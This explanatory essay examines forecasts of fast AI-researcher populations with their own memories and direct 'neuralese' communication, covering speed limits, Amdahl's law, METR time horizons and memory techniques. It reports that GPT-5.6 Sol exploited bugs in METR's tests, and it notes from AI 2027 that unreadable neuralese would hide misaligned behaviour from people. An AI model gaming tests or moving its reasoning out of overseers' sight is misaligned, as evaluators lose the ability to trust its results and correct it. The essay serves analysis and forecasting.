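# Populations of fast AI researchers with their own memories and direct communication

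## What is the scenario, and where does it come from?

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence include a period in which AI systems do most of the research on AI itself, and perhaps on other sciences. In one version, a large population of AI researchers works many times faster than people. Each researcher builds up its own memory and line of thought, and they share what they know directly, without first putting it into sentences. No such population exists as of December 2026, though parts of the scenario do. Writers have described all or part of it since the 1960s.

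Suppose a human researcher and an AI researcher both start on Monday morning trying to find out why the training of a certain small model keeps failing at the same point. The AI works thirty times as fast as the human, a figure that recurs in the forecasts. By lunchtime the human has read two papers and has a guess. The AI has done the equivalent of 120 hours of work, or three working weeks, and has already dropped its first few explanations. Both then send an experiment to the computing cluster, where it runs for six hours. The human goes home. At the AI's speed, those six hours are equivalent to 180 hours for a person, more than a working month, so it turns to other questions while it waits.

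By the following Monday the AI, working around the clock, has done the equivalent of 5,040 hours of human work, or about two and a half years of full-time employment. Like a human colleague after that long on a subject, it has a record of dead ends, some half-tested hypotheses and a sense of which results to distrust. A second AI researcher has spent the same week on a related problem and has a different history. In the scenario, the two share their findings in moments by exchanging the internal numbers they compute with, instead of writing them up.

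### The basic concepts

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. It reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word on average. Its context is the text it can take into account at one time, including its instructions, any documents, and its own earlier output. To write, the model predicts the next token from everything in its context, adds a token, and repeats. To avoid repeating work, it keeps a KV cache, which stores an internal record (keys and values) for each token it has read. It uses these records when writing the next token.

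Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought matters because writing is the main way a standard model carries a long calculation forward. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025, compares such a model to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep jotting down thoughts to know what is going on.

A company can load one set of weights onto many machines and run them side by side. Each running instance is a copy. The copies start out identical and come to differ through what each has in its context. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads the task, writes code or searches for something, reads the result, and continues until it finishes. When the loop ends, the copy keeps only what has been saved outside its context. What an agent keeps from earlier work is its persistent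 state, which may consist of transcripts, notes, files, stored caches or changed weights. Continual learning is improvement from experience after a model's release, through notes or changes to the weights.

### Three properties that can come apart

A speed multiplier of 30 means an AI researcher does in one hour what a comparable human researcher does in 30 hours. A chart in *AI 2027* puts human thought at about ten words per second, so a multiplier of 30 corresponds to 300 words, or roughly 400 tokens, per second.

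An agent has individual memory if its persistent state differs from other agents' and affects what it does next. For example, two copies with the same weights have individual memories if one has spent a month working on optimisers and the other a month on data, and this experience affects how each approaches a new problem. A single archive that every copy consults is also memory, but it does not let each copy develop in its own way.

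In direct communication, also called latent communication, one model passes its internal numbers to another instead of written text. Forecasters often call reasoning or messages in this form, which people cannot read directly, neuralese.

Speed, individual memory and direct communication can each exist without the others. A human scientist has only individual memory. A thousand copies of a model on fast chips have only speed if they start every task with an empty context. Two slow models could exchange internal numbers directly and forget everything an hour later. A population with all three therefore requires three separate technical developments, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

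The properties can also conflict. If agents share everything, they stop having separate histories. If each agent learns by changing its own weights, the agents' internal numbers may drift apart until one agent can no longer interpret another's. *AI 2027* describes a version of this problem between generations of models, in which the newer system's neuralese is as alien to its predecessor as the predecessor's is to people.

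The number of copies is separate from their speed, though the two are easy to confuse because both multiply the amount of work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the difference with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Extra copies help when a task splits into parts, but they have to coordinate, which a single fast worker does not. A group may also hold a greater variety of knowledge and approaches, which is where individual memory would matter.

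### From Good to Forethought

Direct communication between machines is the oldest part of the scenario. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine how it was built and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected medicine and other fields to make "giant strides every month" after that, while human scientists might have to take a back seat. He thought the machines would link up and act as one, and would have an advantage over human committees, which depend on "the slow medium of speech". With tight enough links, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He left it to the machines to suggest how they would communicate.

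Good gave the self-improvement half its best-known form a few years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is such an activity, so the machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he judged that the machine would need to be "ultraparallel" even if computers were perhaps a million times faster than the brain. His dates were too early. In the 1962 essay he guessed 1978, and in the later paper he thought the machine was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century.

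Most later writers use the vocabulary of Bostrom's 2014 book, which distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. Collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds organised to work together. Quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The advantages of digital minds that *Superintelligence 5* lists from Bostrom's chapter include components about ten million times faster than neurons, unlimited duplication and, for at least some kinds of AI, shared memories.

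In a discussion beneath that summary, one reader raised an objection that bears on every later forecast. He argued that adding scientists achieves almost nothing because the research community cannot absorb what its members already produce. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy problems. If absorption is the limit, a population that shares knowledge directly would escape much of it, but if the remaining problems are just harder, better communication would help far less. The readers did not settle the question, and the one who gave the count posted no data with it.

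In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter on the intelligence explosion, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he imagined replacing the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading laboratory with more than 100,000 times as many automated ones, working day and night. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a condensed version by another writer, gives the total as up to 100 million "human-equivalent" researchers, possibly sped up as well. Aschenbrenner put algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year, and expected the automated workforce to make a decade of that progress in less than a year.

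Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a similar scenario as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to the passage quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*, the computing resources used to train a model could then run millions of copies of it, each absorbing information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate "in the same way humans would", so this version does not include direct communication. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the description in January 2026, tied the millions of copies to the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027, and added that slow software or the physical world might limit the model.

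In a 2025 essay on fully automated firms, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extended the discussion to companies in which AI systems would do all the work. He also raised the question of memory in an interview with Amodei, spending about sixteen minutes on whether continual learning is necessary at all.

The cleanest set of assumptions comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that every employee of a company has 30 digital copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which gives the company 900 times its former cognitive labour. The company also has enough extra computing power to run the copies, so the interviewees could ignore the expense of running them. They expected the pace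 of AI progress to increase by a much smaller factor, between 2 and 20.

The stipulation is simple, which makes it both useful and unrealistic. One interviewee thought it highly unlikely that AI researchers would match humans in everything except speed, and expected them to be much better at some things and worse at others. The copies in the hypothetical also write papers and talk to colleagues as people do, only faster. Another interviewee went beyond the stipulation and suggested that employees who share weights might coordinate in ways that people cannot.

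### The AI 2027 population

The fullest description of such a population is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario based on a forecast. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, through successive AI models. Its five writers, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

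In the story, OpenBrain develops Agent-3 in March 2027 and runs 200,000 copies of it. *AI 2027* equates them to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or one such coder for every four copies. Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. A single copy at human speed is already better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed, so about a year passes inside the group each week. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 follow, and a global memory bank joins them into a "near-perfect hive mind". By mid-2028, a century has passed inside that collective in six months, 200 times the human pace.

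Memory and communication also enter the scenario with Agent-3, whose breakthrough is that it no longer has to do all its thinking in words. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, with each token it writes. The internal state that passes between the model's layers consists of several thousand numbers, each holding about 16 bits. Feeding that state back into the early layers could therefore carry more than 1,000 times as much information as a token does. This is an upper limit on capacity, and does not show that a model would have a thousand times as much worth passing on.

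Agent-3's long-term memory likewise consists of lists of numbers rather than written notes. Some memory banks last for a single task, and others may serve all the agents that work for one person, company or type of job. The copies have something like separate memories, since OpenBrain can detach or erase any one copy's memory, but the story soon stops treating them as individuals. By the time of Agent-4, people at OpenBrain use the name "Agent-4" for the whole collective. Individual memory matters less to the story of *AI 2027* than the other two properties.

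Kokotajlo and his co-writers presented neuralese as a guess. To their knowledge, no leading company had put it into its best models by April 2025, probably because it makes training less efficient, but they expected the tradeoff to look much better by April 2027. They also acknowledged that the first AI systems to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English. People would then notice misaligned behaviour far more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

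The table compares the assumptions of five texts. Speeds are multiples of a human researcher's unless the cell gives another comparison.

| Text | Copies | Speed | Memory | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | One machine or several, ideally merging into one | Components about a million times as fast as a neuron | No separate memories described | Direct links, by a method the machines would suggest |
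| Bostrom, 2014, as summarised in *Superintelligence 5* | Any number of duplicates | Components ten million times as fast as neurons | Shared, for some kinds of AI | Signals between components two million times as fast as between neurons |
| Amodei, 2024, as quoted by e-Discovery Team | Millions | 10 to 100 | Copies can work separately on unrelated tasks | As human colleagues collaborate |
| Forethought, 2025 | 30 per employee | 30 | The skills of the employee copied | As human colleagues do, 30 times faster |
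| *AI 2027*, Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 | Banks of numbers, some temporary, some shared | Through the shared banks |
| *AI 2027*, Agent-4 | 300,000 | About 50 | Long-term memory, as in Agent-3 | Neuralese that Agent-3 cannot follow |
| *AI 2027*, Agent-5 | 400,000 | About 200 by mid-2028 | One global memory bank | Through the global bank |

The headcounts are misleading unless they are adjusted for speed. Measured in human-speed workers, Agent-3 equals 1.5 million coders and Agent-4 equals 15 million researchers. Each million of Amodei's copies equals between 10 and 100 million, which is close to Aschenbrenner's figure. Forethought's stipulation yields 900,000 for a research staff of 1,000. The forecasts differ by a factor of about a hundred on the size of the workforce. *AI 2027* also predicts smaller gains than its headcounts suggest. Agent-3's 1.5 million coders make algorithmic progress only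 four times faster, because experiments still need computing power and extra coders bring diminishing returns.

### How the forecast has moved

These forecasts reflect what their writers expected at the time, and the *AI 2027* team has kept revising its own in public. At publication, the team considered 2027 the most likely year, but its medians were somewhat later. In July 2025, a note on the *AI 2027* site moved the median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report drawing on *The Guardian*, reported that the team expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per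 cent of the predicted pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 per cent.

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), posted in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That is the point at which a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), posted in August, shortened the forecasts slightly.

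The large change came on 10 November 2026 with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. From this, the update derived a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration that large by November was under 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. A surprise of that size is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to be cautious about the model's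 next output.

Others who follow the same evidence are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Naam objects more sharply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that forecasts of this kind greatly overstate how long a real research task AI can complete, and that the gap is widening. The dispute is about timing; the figures for copies, speed and memory in *AI 2027* have not been revised, and the updates do little to test them.

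Of the three properties, speed is the furthest along in December 2026. Models read and write much faster than people, and laboratories have this year run large groups of agents on research problems, though the agents still have to wait for experiments to run. Individual memory exists in a limited form. Agents keep transcripts, notes and files, which account for most of the differences between copies. Direct communication is still mostly experimental. In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta built a model that feeds its internal numbers back into itself in place of written reasoning, but it does not send those numbers to other models. AI researchers working in groups still communicate mostly in text.

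## How much faster than people could AI researchers run?

Existing figures for AI speed measure different things. Token speed is how many tokens one copy writes per second. Completion time is how long an agent takes to finish a task, including the time it spends running code, loading pages and undoing mistakes. Total work is what all the copies produce together. A company can raise total work by buying more chips, without making any copy faster. A copy that writes twice as fast may finish a task hardly any sooner if it spends most of its time waiting for tests to run.

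Figures from the laboratories often measure total work rather than the speed of each agent. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's internal data, reports 5.7 "agent days" of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. An agent day is eight hours of continuous running, so each researcher's agents now run for a total of about 46 hours a day. This is possible because researchers run several agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least 4 agents simultaneously, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. The elevenfold rise in total work would look the same if every agent worked at human speed.

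### What sets token speed

A model writes its tokens one at a time, because each one depends on those before it. For every token, the chips calculate with the model's weights. A large model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, far more than fits in the small, fast memory next to a standard chip's arithmetic units, so the chips have to read them from slower memory each time. Suppose one token requires 200 gigabytes of weights, and a group of chips can together read 20,000 gigabytes per second. Reading the weights then takes a hundredth of a second, so no copy of the model on those chips can write more than 100 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is.

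Reading the weights takes the same time whether one copy needs them or a hundred do. Operators therefore collect many copies into a batch and write one token for each of them in a single pass. Every extra copy still adds a little time, since it needs its own arithmetic and its own KV cache, which the chips must store and consult. If the shared reading takes 10 milliseconds and each copy adds 0.1, a batch of B copies takes 10 + 0.1B milliseconds per token. These figures are invented, but they show the shape of the trade:

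| Copies in the batch | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 91 | 909 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 400 | 20 | 8,000 |

The same chips can run 400 slow copies or 10 fast ones. Going from 400 to 10 makes each copy about 4.5 times faster but cuts the total output by almost 90 per cent. The amount of thinking a stock of chips can do therefore depends on how fast each copy runs. The KV cache also grows with the context. An agent that has worked on one problem for days and has a long record in its context takes up more memory than a fresh one, so fewer such agents fit in a batch.

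Operators can get past the ceiling of 100 in several ways. They can spread the weights over more chips so that each chip reads a smaller share, though this stops helping once the chips spend most of their time passing results to one another. They can use chips that hold the weights in memory on the chip itself, as Cerebras and Groq do. This memory is much faster but small, so a large model needs many chips. They can have a small model draft several tokens ahead and the large model check the draft in a single pass, which saves time because a model can check tokens in parallel but must write them one after another. Or they can serve a smaller model. In early 2026, ordinary services delivered a few dozen to a few hundred tokens per second to one user, and specialised chips exceeded 1,000 with smaller models.

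Customers pay much more for faster service. In May, the programmer Peter Steinberger ran 100 copies of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for 30 days, at a cost of $1.3 million. Without OpenAI's faster service, Fast Mode, the bill would have been about $300,000, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. These are list prices, and the cost to OpenAI may differ.

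### Forty-one tokens per second

A large research run gives a rough idea of how fast agents work in practice. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 agents worked at the same time, the effort lasted about 88 hours, and the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. Eighty-eight hours is 316,800 seconds, so:

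130,000,000,000 ÷ (10,000 × 316,800) ≈ 41 tokens per second per agent

The result could be wrong by a factor of two or so. OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run, so the average number at work was probably below 10,000, which would make the true rate higher. The token count may also include groups that worked on other versions of the problem, which would make the true rate lower. The figure of 41 is an average over everything an agent did, including waiting for code to run, so the model was faster than that while writing.

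Each agent wrote 41 tokens, or about 31 words, per second. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240, so each agent wrote about 12 times as fast as a person talks and 8 times as fast as a person reads. Over the whole run, it wrote about 13 million tokens, which would take someone 45 days to read aloud without a break. But *AI 2027* puts human thought at ten words per second, and by that measure the agent was only about three times as fast as a person. Matching Agent-3, which runs at thirty times human speed in that scenario, would require writing ten times as fast as the agent did.

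These ratios are a poor measure of how fast the agents were thinking, because the amount of thought behind a token varies enormously. One test shows this by forbidding written reasoning, so that the model has to answer at once. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which drew on 43 benchmarks, found that GPT-5.5 could answer, half the time, questions that take people about three minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the newer model at somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because GPT-6 Astra comes close to the top score on the suite. On questions of that sort, a model can do a quarter of an hour of human work with a few tokens that arrive in seconds, which is hundreds of times faster. A model can also write thousands of tokens without making progress, and a mathematician can think all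 morning without writing anything.

Many headline token counts also combine the tokens a model reads with those it writes. Steinberger's 100 agents used 603 billion tokens in a month, more than four times the output of the Navier–Stokes run. They made 7.6 million requests, so each request used about 79,000 tokens on average. Nearly all of those tokens must have been context that the model read, much of it repeatedly.

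### How long the tasks take

For research, completion time matters more than token speed, but there is less evidence about it. The evaluator METR does not publish exact times because they depend on the company serving the model and the software around it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete. METR attributes this partly to agents writing code faster, but more to their taking fewer steps. They often write a program in one go where a person would try, test and revise, and they look up less.

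The time a task takes also varies a lot between models. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a simulation on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6 per cent, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7 per cent. By OpenAI's account, Sol had finished the tasks in a broad index of benchmarks in 61 per cent less time than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and scored within a point of it. So the highest-scoring model may not be the fastest, and a single release can nearly halve the time a task takes. Even 40 minutes per task is similar to the pace of many office workers.

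The best-known measurements of AI progress, METR's time horizons, are also stated in hours, but they measure the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not its speed. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long each one takes them. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is one half, so an agent with a horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person eight hours. The agent itself may take twenty minutes or two days.

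METR published its most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. The update also found that models did much worse on work without a checkable answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Designing good evaluations is an ordinary part of an AI researcher's job, so this failure matters more here than another doubling on coding tasks would.

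Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR's earlier suite, which it used until this year's update, gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks, relying on estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) found that one correction to its statistical model might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60 per cent cut. Cheating can change the estimates even more. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June, exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same software. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark),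 METR* also points out that most tasks that take people 16 hours or more are not self-contained, so as tasks get longer, a test made of self-contained ones becomes less like the work it is meant to represent.

Inside the companies, agents can handle only much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. From these data and similar data from Google, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of that gap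 arises because METR bases its task lengths on contractors who know as little about each task as a new employee would, while an expert who knows the codebase might finish in a fraction of the time.

Frequent failures also make a model slower than it looks, because somebody has to notice them. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours. An agent spends one hour on each attempt, a colleague spends another hour checking it, and half the attempts succeed. A good result then takes two attempts on average, or four hours, so the agent delivers only twice as fast as the person despite working eight times as fast. Even this assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which is often false. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, where retrying is useless, and had mixed results on the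 rest.

### What waiting does to a fast researcher

The checking in that example does not get faster when the agent does. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the general rule in 1967 for programs that run on several processors, and it applies to any project in which only some of the work speeds up.

Let a project take one unit of time at human speed. Call s the share of that time that stays the same, such as waiting for an experiment, and let everything else run k times faster. The waiting still takes s. The rest took 1 − s and now takes (1 − s)/k. The whole project therefore runs faster by a factor of

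1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k)

If a fifth of a project is waiting and the rest runs 30 times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/30, or about 0.227, of its original time, which makes it 4.4 times faster. Waiting then takes up 88 per cent of the new duration. However fast the rest runs, the project's overall speedup cannot exceed 1/s, where s is the share of the original time spent waiting. Here that limit is 5.

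| Share spent waiting | Rest runs 10 times faster | 30 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 23 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 12 | 17 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Once thinking is fast, nearly all the remaining gains come from speeding up everything else. If a fifth of the project is spent waiting, raising the researcher's speed from 30 to 100 times a person's gains almost nothing, while halving the waiting share at 30 times raises the overall speed-up from 4.4 to 7.7. Forethought's interviewees expected 30-fold faster thinking to speed up progress by between 2 and 20 times. If the speed were the only change, those answers would correspond to waiting shares of about 48 and 2 per cent, so most of their disagreement could come from different views of how much of AI research is waiting.

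Human review is one such part. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the chemical engineers Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of coding agents to work on problems in optimisation and physical science. Within weeks the agents produced notes, drafts and proofs that the researchers estimate would take them months to review. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Mathematics can avoid this delay because computers can check formal proofs, but few other fields have an equivalent. After the 88-hour Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI formalised and verified the result in another 17 hours.

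A fast researcher can, however, change the share of its time spent waiting. It can work on another question while an experiment runs, which lets it finish more projects, although each takes as long as before. It can guess an experiment's five most likely outcomes and start the follow-up to each without waiting for the result. If one guess is right, this saves a round of waiting and wastes the other four follow-ups. It can also think for longer and design a smaller experiment that answers the same question. All of these use abundant thinking or extra computing power to save time, and how far this is possible in AI research is the subject of a long dispute about compute.

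### One fast researcher or many slow ones

Amdahl's formula also applies when k is the number of copies and s is the share of a job that must be done in sequence. If half of a project is sequential, thirty human-speed copies finish it 1.9 times faster than one of them would. A single researcher at 30 times human speed finishes it 30 times faster, if nothing else holds it up. In principle, the fast researcher can do anything the thirty copies can, at least as quickly, by taking their jobs in turn. The copies can't always match its speed, because someone may have to work through the fourth idea in a chain before anyone can have the fifth.

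METR uses a similar distinction to decide what counts as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a thousand workers could each do one. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Workers in a group also have to keep one another informed. Ten workers form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950, and ten thousand form about 50 million. In a large group, therefore, not everyone can talk to everyone else, and OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members communicated only with each other. A single fast researcher is limited instead by how much it can keep in its context.

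So far we have compared one researcher at thirty times normal speed with thirty at normal speed, which assumes equal total output. On real chips, running more copies raises the total but slows each copy. In the invented example above, 10 copies write 909 tokens a second between them and 400 copies write 8,000. Suppose that machine has a job of one million tokens, a tenth of which must be written in sequence. Ten copies finish in about 35 minutes, 100 copies in 36, and 400 in 85. If only a thousandth is sequential, the order reverses, and the times are about 18 minutes, just under 4, and 3. The best number of copies therefore depends on the job, and even a small sequential share can favour fewer, faster copies.

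Running many copies also helps when the hard part is finding the right idea and each attempt is a separate chance to find it. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds. Copies of one model are not independent, though. GPT-5, for example, failed every time on the same third of tasks. In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI tried to get round this by giving groups different versions of the problem and encouraging them to take different approaches. Slow copies also lose less thinking time than a fast one when all they can do is wait for an experiment.

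## What would give an AI researcher a memory and a development of its own?

By default, an AI researcher has no memory or development of its own. Copies differ only in their contexts, which disappear when their sessions end, so the next copy to work on a problem has no record of what the last one tried.

An agent's session has to end when its context is full, and a fast agent fills its context sooner. At the pace of the agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, an agent's own writing would fill a million-token context in about seven hours, and the documents and program output it reads would fill it even sooner. Any project longer than one session depends on what the agent saves.

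### What an agent can save

The simplest thing to save is the transcript, which contains the instructions, everything the model wrote and the output of every command it ran. The software around the model records it automatically. A later session continues by loading the transcript back into the context, and the model must process all of it again. Once the transcript outgrows the context, the software usually has the model summarise the older parts, and the agent continues without whatever the summary left out.

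Notes are shorter because the agent chooses what goes into them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a system in which notes are ordinary files that an agent reads and edits with the tools it already uses for code. Several agents can share a store, some with read-only access. A log records which agent and session each note came from, so a developer can undo a bad one. The Japanese company Rakuten, a customer, credits this memory with a 97 per cent cut in its agents' first-pass errors, but the announcement doesn't describe the comparison behind that figure. In May 2026, Anthropic added a scheduled process called dreaming, which goes over past sessions and picks out what is worth keeping (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Developers can let it rewrite the memory by itself or approve the changes first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

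A useful research note has to include the conditions under which a result held. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, built a library in which each entry pairs the record of an experiment with a lesson about when the finding applies, what the evidence supports, and whether to put more resources into that line of work. The agent consults the library before a resource-intensive experiment. If the agent can't tell from the entries whether the experiment is worth running, it runs a small pilot and files the result. On 25 machine-learning topics, this agent scored 13.1 per cent higher than the best competing system and used 11.4 per cent fewer tokens. However, the library starts empty for every topic, so what the agent learns in one project doesn't carry over to the next.

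An operator can also save the KV cache, so that a new session can load it and continue without reading everything again. But the cache is large. A hypothetical model with 60 layers might store a key and a value of 1,000 numbers each for every token in every layer. At two bytes per number, that is 240,000 bytes per token, so the cache for a context of 100,000 tokens would take up 24 gigabytes. The text itself takes up about 400 kilobytes, so the cache is about 60,000 times larger.

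Finally, a developer can fine-tune the model, or train it further, on an agent's experience. Changing every weight produces a new model as large as the old one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For example, a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix holds 16 million numbers. LoRA can add to it the product of two thin matrices, 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000, which together hold 128,000 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many.

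| What the agent keeps | Main cost | How it gets lost | Who can use a duplicate | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Rereading it in each session | It outgrows the context | Any model | Yes |
| Notes and knowledge bases | Deciding what to write and what to look up | The agent omits it, overwrites it or fails to find it | Any model | Yes |
| Saved KV cache | Storage | The operator deletes it or changes the weights | Copies with the same weights | No |
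| Fine-tuned weights or a LoRA add-on | Training, and testing the result | Later training overwrites it | For an add-on, copies with the same base weights | No, except by testing what the model does |

### Learning through the weights

Agents already improve from experience by keeping notes. Improving by updating their weights is harder because new training damages old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Training changes the weights to reduce the model's errors on the current examples. The same weights also hold everything else the model can do, and the calculation does not count damage to skills that the new examples do not use.

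O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested how well a model retains facts as it is trained on new ones. They used invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. They trained a small open model on 20 facts, one after another, and then asked it about the first 19. When the training data for each fact repeated a single statement, the model answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly. When the data contained 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46 per cent correctly. The untrained model gave acceptable answers 91 per cent of the time when the fact was in its prompt, though under more lenient marking. Writing a fact in a notes file is still a better way for a model to remember it than training.

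Whether the model retained a fact depended almost entirely on how it learned later ones. It also kept some trace of the facts it forgot. In the repeated-statement runs, the model could no longer answer any questions about some facts, yet it still rated the original sentences as much more likely than it had before training. Typically, 69 per cent of the initial increase remained.

Making models larger may not solve the problem, since *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system for training on experience from deployment, cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as models grow. But part of it may have a simple fix. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting to the numbers that determine how readily a model writes tokens that rarely appear in the new data. A one-line change to the training procedure removed between 39 and 68 per cent of the forgetting in models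 of up to 12 billion weights. The change has to be in place during training, since correcting the same numbers afterwards recovered less than 5 per cent.

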